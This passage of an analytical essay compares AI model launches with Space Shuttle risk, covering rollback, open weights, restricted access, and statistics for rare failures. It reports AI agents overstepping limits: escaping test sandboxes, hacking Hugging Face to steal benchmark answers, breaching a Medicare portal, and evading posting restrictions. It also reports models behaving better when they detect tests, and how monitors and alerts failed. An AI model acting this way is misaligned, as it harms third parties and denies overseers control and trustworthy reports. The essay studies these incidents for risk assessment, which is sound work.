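The suspension confirms that a company can switch off a hosted model within hours, even one that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic did not want to suspend the model. It had the same report as the government, or a very similar one, and judged the model safe enough to leave running. A quick shutdown helps only if someone with the power to order it thinks the evidence is strong enough, and people may well disagree in the same way about early evidence of a serious fault.

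Competition makes a voluntary withdrawal less likely. At launch, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks because it was short of computing capacity. In July, it instead made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If competition keeps a company from dropping its best model from a subscription, the company will probably hesitate to withdraw that model altogether over an ambiguous warning.

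Much of the harm fell on customers. Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, and Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, describes those in Europe as collateral damage in an American dispute. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that in Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Still, few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been public for only three days, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. The same order a year after launch would have been far more disruptive, so this case is a fairly mild test of the harm a withdrawal can do.

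Anthropic's lasting remedy was a new, better classifier that blocks some requests to Fable 5. Customers in effect returned to an older model during the suspension, but Anthropic did not make that permanent, and it did not announce any retraining of Fable 5. The hacking ability stayed in the weights. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, so Anthropic is rolling back single requests and keeping the new model for everything else. This preserves nearly all of the gain in capability, but safety depends on the classifier.

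A shuttle that lost a main engine during the climb could turn back to Florida, and the suspension of Fable 5 resembled that abort. The suspension was expensive and disruptive but possible, because the model had never left computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

### Weights that anyone can copy

A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Forkast points out that anyone can copy the 1.4 terabytes of weights for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and run them offline. Users can also remove the safeguards. Moonshot could delete its download page or publish a safer successor, but it could not delete other people's copies or make them switch. Stolen weights create the same problem, except that fewer people have them and the developer may not know who they are.

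Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined its hacking skills. Their joint report is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. But it was much weaker than the best closed models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, K3 never gained full control over what the program executed, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. Moonshot then published the weights.

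Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company built it on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning. This time Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3.

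The new training would have raised the score by 57.5 points, but the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. People can now download a model that does far better on this test than its predecessor, even though its developer tried to limit its performance. The improvement is larger than the ".1" in the model's name would lead people to expect.

Moonshot could not withdraw K3.1 Pro's weights after publishing them, which changed what it had to do before release. Anthropic could leave a dangerous ability in Fable 5's weights and put a filter in front of it, because it could improve the filter three weeks later. A filter is little use on a published model, since users can run the model without it. The developer has to change the model itself before publication. Even that may not last, because someone with suitable data and enough computing power can train the missing skill back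 in. Moonshot had about eleven days between launching K3.1 Pro on its own servers and publishing the weights, and this was its last chance to change its mind.

A new model generation is most like a shuttle after ignition when its developer publishes the weights. NASA could not shut down a burning booster and relied on it not failing, much as the developer relies on the checks it made before release. But a booster burned for about two minutes, while a published model remains available for years. In that time it may become more dangerous as people build better tools around it, or less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

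### What people keep after a shutdown

Even when a company controls the weights, people keep what they have already got from the model. A hacker who has used it to find a flaw in popular software can exploit the flaw until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. By then, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A flaw that an attacker keeps secret will usually last longer, because the maintainers don't know to look for it. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that it knew of no bypass of Fable 5 that had led to harm. If one had, the shutdown would have stopped further use but left the attacker with the results.

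Competitors can also keep a model's answers and use large numbers of them to train their own models. This process, called distillation, copies part of the stronger model's ability. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Fable, according to Forkast. If the accusation is true, a model with public weights now has some of Fable 5's abilities, and switching off Fable 5 would not remove them.

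These cases are more like Columbia than Challenger. Ending Columbia's flight early would not have repaired the damage from its launch.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users can also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available for fifteen months, and OpenAI had rolled back an update that April that made it flatter users. Many users protested the removal. Some missed GPT-4o's warmer manner or wrote about it as a friend, and others had built their work around it. Within about a day Altman announced that paying subscribers could have it back, and he later called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work.

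OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said that by then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

The episode partly supports people who trust in rollback, because OpenAI put an older model back into service within days. But it also shows that removing a model can fail for reasons unrelated to engineering. OpenAI would probably have kept GPT-4o withdrawn if the model had been helping people build weapons. OpenAI's response to a slow, disputed harm, such as users becoming too emotionally dependent, is harder to predict, because the users most affected would have been among those most opposed to losing the model. A shuttle crew in trouble, by contrast, would have welcomed an abort and would not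 have become harder to persuade as the flight went on.

### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Because so much is hard to undo, a company can try to learn about a model by first giving it to only a few people. Anthropic did this before Fable 5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It kept models of this class from the general public from 7 April to 9 June 2026 because it feared an increase in large-scale cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's page for the access program, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and on 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, supported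 the restriction on the grounds that the software industry needed time to prepare.

In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model marked 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094, or 62.4%, were real and serious. At the same rate, the full set would contain nearly 3,900 such flaws. The main lesson, which a benchmark would not have revealed, was that finding flaws had become easy but people could not verify, report and fix them fast enough. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

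People disagree about how much safer this made anyone. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's own count, which covers flaws of all severities. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had disclosed, or 6%. The security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His main objection, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), was that the company would not release details. Anthropic answers that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix helps attackers, and that many fixes were still on the way. That is a good reason for delay, but the delay left outsiders with little to check. Garrity (2026), who tracked the disclosures, notes that Anthropic did not update its public record until the program was almost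 five months old.

Unauthorized users also got past the restriction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it two weeks later. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could shut intruders out once it found them, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

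A more basic weakness was that the partners were the wrong people to test public safeguards. Anthropic had given these trusted defenders the model so that they could use its hacking skills. Fable 5 was meant to keep those skills from everyone else. It depended on new classifiers that Anthropic and outside specialists had tested for thousands of hours but the public had never used. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said the company had "yet to develop" sufficiently strong safeguards. One week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards robust enough for a general release. They may have been almost finished on 2 June, but Anthropic had mostly learned about other things from the nine weeks of restricted use.

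Shuttle flights had no equivalent to this gradual widening of access. NASA limited the crew to two on its test flights, but every flight still fired both boosters at full power. Anthropic could expand access from 50 organizations to 200 and stop there if something went wrong. The move from 200 organizations to the public was much bigger, and the dispute that took Fable 5 offline began two days later.

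A company also cannot wait as long as it likes. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards. Three months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale. The two companies' categories differ, but a restricted release probably gives defenders closer to months than years. In the first few weeks, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws.

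## What a record of safe launches says about the next one

A company about to launch a new model generation cannot test it for long, so it will be tempted to rely on its record of successful launches. NASA had the same kind of reassurance in January 1986, when shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew.

### Twenty-four safe flights

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, and one flight has no effect on the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24, which stays fairly high even when flying is very dangerous.

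| Chance of a loss on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 78.6% |
| 1 in 25 | 37.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 8.0% |

Statisticians often summarize a clean record by its 95% upper bound, the loss rate that would produce such a long safe run only 5% of the time. For the shuttle's 24 safe flights, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. By this standard, the record ruled out only loss rates worse than about one flight in eight or nine.

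By a shortcut called the rule of three, the upper bound after n safe flights is about 3/n. This works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For 24 flights, the rule gives 12.5%. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 300,000 safe flights, which would take about 33,000 years at nine a year.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It assumes that every loss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the first flight. After s losses in n flights, the chance of a loss on the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before its 25th flight, so the estimate for that flight is 1 in 26. This is crude, because the starting assumption is too pessimistic for a vehicle designed to return, but it is much closer to the shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights than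 the odds NASA's managers gave at the time.

### Odds from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

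The 24 safe flights could hardly settle this disagreement. The chance of that record was 99.98% if the managers were right and 78.6% if the engineers were, so it favoured the managers by a factor of only 1.27. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in the managers. It would have taken about 300 safe flights to favour the managers by 20 to 1. A single loss is much stronger evidence, because it is 1,000 times as likely if the engineers were right. After Challenger, the whole record favoured the engineers by nearly 800 to 1.

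Feynman argued that engineers could estimate the risk better from troubles and near failures than by counting safe returns. If the true risk was not tiny, these problems would show up in flights and tests well before a disaster. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that meant at least one surprise in 500 engine flights. NASA's managers put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 for the engines too.

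Earlier solid-fuel rockets also provided evidence about the shuttle's boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed. Many of those failures came from design errors in a rocket's first few flights, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it a little under 1 in 100. A shuttle had two boosters, so even the lower rate implied a risk of around 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone.

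NASA knew about this kind of evidence and set it aside. Harry Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a study for a mission carrying plutonium found that such boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Jones traces this habit to Apollo. An analysis had given that program less than a 5% chance of success, and NASA's chief stopped such work because he feared the numbers would harm the program. Apollo then lost nobody in space, which seemed to confirm that NASA could do without such analysis, but a few safe Moon flights could not show that, for the same reason that 24 shuttle flights could not.

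### The risk at 31°F

The 25th flight launched in much colder weather than any earlier flight, but all of these calculations assume it carried the same risk. Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later asked what NASA could have worked out the night before the launch. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to their 1989 paper, in which they argue that the most important question was the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F.

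"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" used O-ring records from 23 of the launches before the Challenger accident, including those without damage. It applied logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes by a fixed amount with each degree. It estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure in the joints between booster segments at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. By these estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk to about a sixth.

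The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F extrapolates 22 degrees beyond the data. The statisticians also knew by then which part had failed and that temperature mattered. The comparison is still instructive because a count of safe flights doesn't account for the weather, so it becomes less informative as the conditions of the next launch differ more from those of earlier ones.

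### How the shuttle's risk changed

Near the end of the shuttle program, NASA used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the early missions had been. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes Florida Today's report that the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and had fallen to 1 in 90 by 2011. Another version of the analysis gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.

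If the figures in Florida Today are right, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely was about 7%. Either NASA was very lucky or the estimates are somewhat too high. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle program, said there was "no way to know at the time". That is fair for some of the dangers, but the booster record already implied a risk of around 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure.

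The safe flights did little to reduce the danger. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that risk fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%. After NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, more debris hit the orbiter and the risk rose by about 80%. The first flight with the higher risk was in December 1998. A risk assessment from that year had put the odds of losing a shuttle at 1 in 234.

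Careful analysis before the Challenger disaster would have helped but would not have been enough. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before that launch, the shuttle's 25th, was about five times what a detailed study of the known dangers would have predicted. They found a similar gap in nuclear power, where a major study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and the world has had three in about 15,000.

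### Carrying a record over to a new design

Shuttle flights used much the same vehicle each time. A new AI generation may have a new base model, far more reinforcement learning, or both, so its predecessors' record is weaker evidence about its safety. Suppose a company has launched ten generations without a serious failure. If all ten count in full, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious failure at the next launch is 26%, and Laplace's rule estimates the chance at about 8%. If the designs differ so much that each launch counts as only a quarter of a trial, the bound rises to 70% and the estimate to about 22%. Nobody knows how much to discount past launches, and the right amount probably varies from one kind of fault to another.

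An older model's safety record gives no evidence about faults that could only appear with abilities it lacks. For example, a model that cannot find unknown flaws in well-defended software cannot misuse that skill, so its clean record doesn't show whether a model with the skill would misuse it, however many conversations the record covers.

Evidence did carry over from the American Thor rocket to its successor, Delta. Thor failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Engineers then developed Delta from it, replacing the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues found that Delta had almost none of the hidden early risk of other new rockets, because Thor's failures had already exposed most of it. So an earlier record can apply to a successor when people know which parts they kept and which they changed. AI developers are in a worse position, because training adjusts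 a great many weights at once and they cannot identify the part that used to fail.

How much carries over from one model to the next can partly be measured. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used the benchmark scores of older models to predict those of newer ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the predictions drew on 23 older models. The typical error was 23% when the predictions also used one of R1's own scores to estimate the rest, and 5% when they used ten. Skills therefore follow fairly regular patterns across models, but someone has to run a few tests on a new model to find out where it fits.

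The best evidence on misbehaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at its measured rates of misbehaviour in real use.

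The simulation scored no better overall than a much simpler forecast, that each fault would be as common as in the previous model. It came closer for only 11 of the 20 faults. It did better on faults whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for 8 of those 11. So for familiar, fairly common faults, the previous model's record is decent evidence about the next one. But all these models belonged to the GPT-5 series, and the pattern might not hold for a larger change between models.

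One new fault did appear within the series, when GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have revealed this before release. But for GPT-5.4, they predicted it in 1.7 replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers can probably reduce.

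### One conversation in a million

AI developers have a great advantage over NASA because they get evidence much faster. On a service with ten million conversations a day, a fault that appears in one conversation in a million will appear about ten times a day. If the company tests the new model on 10,000 conversations before launch, it has a 1% chance of seeing the fault. With a million test conversations the chance is 63%, and with three million it is 95%, as the rule of three suggests.

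The first case should occur about two and a half hours after launch on average, and about ten should occur by the end of the day. If the company could recognize every case and saw none that day, it could set a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate, which is faster than any rocket program can collect such evidence.

Recognizing the cases is harder. If an automatic monitor catches one case in five, it will flag about two of the ten on the first day. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, those two will be mixed in with 1,000 false alarms. All ten users will already have received their answers.

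Simulating a launch provides some of this evidence before the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Models also seldom recognize the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. It recognized some traditional tests almost every time, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test would get misleadingly good results on those.

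Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public conversations. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that 95% of forecasts from one public collection were within about a factor of 11 of the true rate.

However, OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulated run of a million conversations.

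Developers can also study smaller models first, which NASA could not do with a smaller shuttle. Smaller models cost less to train and test, and a fault found in testing them harms nobody. But they can be misleading. For example, training on insecure code produced broad misalignment in GPT-4o but almost none in GPT-4o-mini.

### Forecasting from small samples

Some researchers try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability for each test request, instead of only recording whether one answer was harmful. The highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the sample of requests grows, and the researchers extend that trend to larger samples.

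For example, suppose that the worst request in 100 draws a harmful answer with probability 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

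The researchers tested this method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. From 900 requests, they forecast the worst result among 90,000 requests. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but a forecast of 1% could still mean an actual value of 0.1% or 10%. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

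The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of request after launch as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model, and both are likely after a large increase in capability. The trend can fail to reveal a fault that depends on a trigger phrase, because all measured probabilities may be close to zero if no test request contains the phrase.

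Even ordinary changes of wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more effective. One question had about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about 200,000.

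Angell and colleagues measure such small probabilities by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered version gives harmful answers one time in ten, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give each of them, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it on fairly small models that answer without lengthy reasoning.

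Methods for even rarer events are at an early stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only in tiny models of up to four layers, and the event was only that the model would choose a particular next token. Some existing methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero because they never found an input that produced the event. Another tended to estimate too high. Overestimating is usually the better error for a safety decision, but neither kind of method can yet be used to determine whether a company's new model has a one-in-a-billion fault.

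### When the opportunity is rare

A fault may also be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Suppose an AI agent would destroy a company's backups in one case out of 20 when it had access to them and they stood in the way of its task, and that this situation arises once a day on a service with ten million conversations a day. After 30 days, the developer has records of 300 million conversations, but the agent could have shown this fault in only 30 of them. There is a 21% chance that it destroyed no backups in any of those 30.

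If only 30 of the 300 million conversations gave the model an opportunity to cause destruction, and it caused none, the 95% upper bound on the chance that it would, given the opportunity, is about 10%. The 300 million conversations are therefore little better as evidence about this danger than 30 shuttle flights would have been about the O-rings. A developer who divided by the total number of conversations would get an upper bound of 1 in 100 million and be falsely reassured.

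The mistake becomes serious when opportunities multiply. If customers start giving agents access to their backups and the situation arises 1,000 times a day, the same model will destroy about 50 sets of backups a day, without any update. A more capable generation makes this more likely, because customers trust it with more access and it can do more with the access it has.

Developers can create the opportunity artificially by giving an agent fake backups thousands of times before launch. This is the best answer to the problem when they have thought of the danger and the agent cannot tell that the backups are fake. It works less well for a danger nobody has imagined. It fails for the kind of model Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which would behave well until it had a real chance to take over, and millions of ordinary conversations would not test for that danger either.

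## Use inside the company before the public launch

The company that built a new model has usually been using it for weeks or months before the public can. Its staff and their AI agents use the model to work on code, experiments and the company's own systems. This period of internal use is part of the case against watching only public launches.

### From training to release

Training has no clear end. During reinforcement learning, engineers save copies of the model and test them while the run continues. Some tests give the model tools and hours to work. Once a copy seems useful, employees start writing software with it and leave agents running experiments overnight. Outside partners may get access next. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to businesses first so they could deal with weaknesses in their software, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

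*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes three ways internal use differs from public use. The company may configure the model differently, for instance without the filters that customers get. It gives the model privileged access, which can include source code and computing clusters. The work also has higher stakes because it may include building the next model.

AI already does a good deal of OpenAI's research work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Axios reported that Astra was also the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. A fault in an internal model can therefore reach its successor, much as the habit of mentioning goblins passed into GPT-5.5.

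### How long the private lead lasts

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote on 5 September 2026 that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux added that the company had brought some of its plans forward by six months because productivity had jumped so much. Sottiaux was partly promoting a model that had come out two days earlier, so the six months may be an exaggeration. But the statement leaves little doubt that staff had been working with Astra for some time before its release.

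Sottiaux did not say when they started, but other dates give a minimum for the interval before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company determined on 7 August, 27 days before the release, that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a model from the same family was already in internal tests on 19 July. OpenAI had delayed Astra's release to review its safety practices, so a long interval can reflect caution as well as private advantage.

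By 8 September, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI was using another unreleased model internally. It announced that day that this model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem at once.

Anthropic had to build and test Claude Mythos Preview before sharing it with partners, so the company's lead over the public was longer than the partners' nine-week lead.

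### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of a developer's own agents happened in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to steal the benchmark's answers. METR's independent review found that roughly 700 agents took part directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

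One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, but the main cause was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. A review triggered by a public launch would never have covered it, and a review limited to unusually large models might have missed it too.

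The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Sabin reports. They also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

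Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It told the public on 16 July, before it knew which model had attacked it, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Accounts conflict over who noticed first. In its July post, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asserts that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

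### The Medicare portal

Another breach took much longer to become known. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

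According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach happened during "internal training and evaluation", so it did not come from a customer's use of a released product. The agent read parts of the server's internal program files and created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later. OpenAI later apologized for the breach and its handling of it.

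### What else OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder failure. OpenAI was letting some staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's chat system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website for programmers. Earlier models had given up when they hit such restrictions. The harm was slight, and OpenAI soon closed the post, although other people had already picked up the method and used it in a public contest.

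OpenAI disclosed that incident itself, but it did not disclose another. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers published their findings in September, and that OpenAI admitted only then that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". That policy made more sense when a misaligned model could only write objectionable text.

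California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. These are one side's allegations, and the count of incidents is a poor measure of their severity, since it could include many as minor as the misplaced post.

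Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

### Risk without public feedback

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had raised the general worry more than a year earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that researchers know least about the systems that companies use internally, since outsiders may never examine them. It also warns that internal use may be a loophole in rules meant to limit the risks of the most advanced AI.

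*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that when a public model misbehaves, people complain and the company often fixes it, but internal use produces no such public signal. OpenAI has argued for gradual release on the grounds that public use makes models safer by exposing their faults. If so, a long period of private use carries risk without that benefit. Users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records.

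In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch proposes outside auditors for all internal deployments and mandatory logs for untested models. Linch also doubts that OpenAI would have disclosed the attack if Hugging Face had not gone public first. This is speculation, but the wiki episode makes it more plausible.

### Whether staff can stop a model in time

A model is arguably safer inside the company than anywhere else. Its users are few, expert and unlikely to be criminals, and they can switch it off without disrupting customers such as hospitals. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports this. Staff saw faults that the existing tests had missed, paused access, built new tests from those faults and then restored limited use. Customers had protested over GPT-4o, but none did when OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face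 attack.

But a few researchers can start a test that involves hundreds of agents, and nobody reads everything those agents do. Expertise didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. Like the engineers who examined the shuttle's O-rings, OpenAI's staff had evidence of the fault and continued.

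A quick shutdown also requires someone to notice the problem. Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. Its new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this had worked perfectly in July, the agents might have had about an hour after detection. The intrusion lasted around 60 hours, according to the complaint. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

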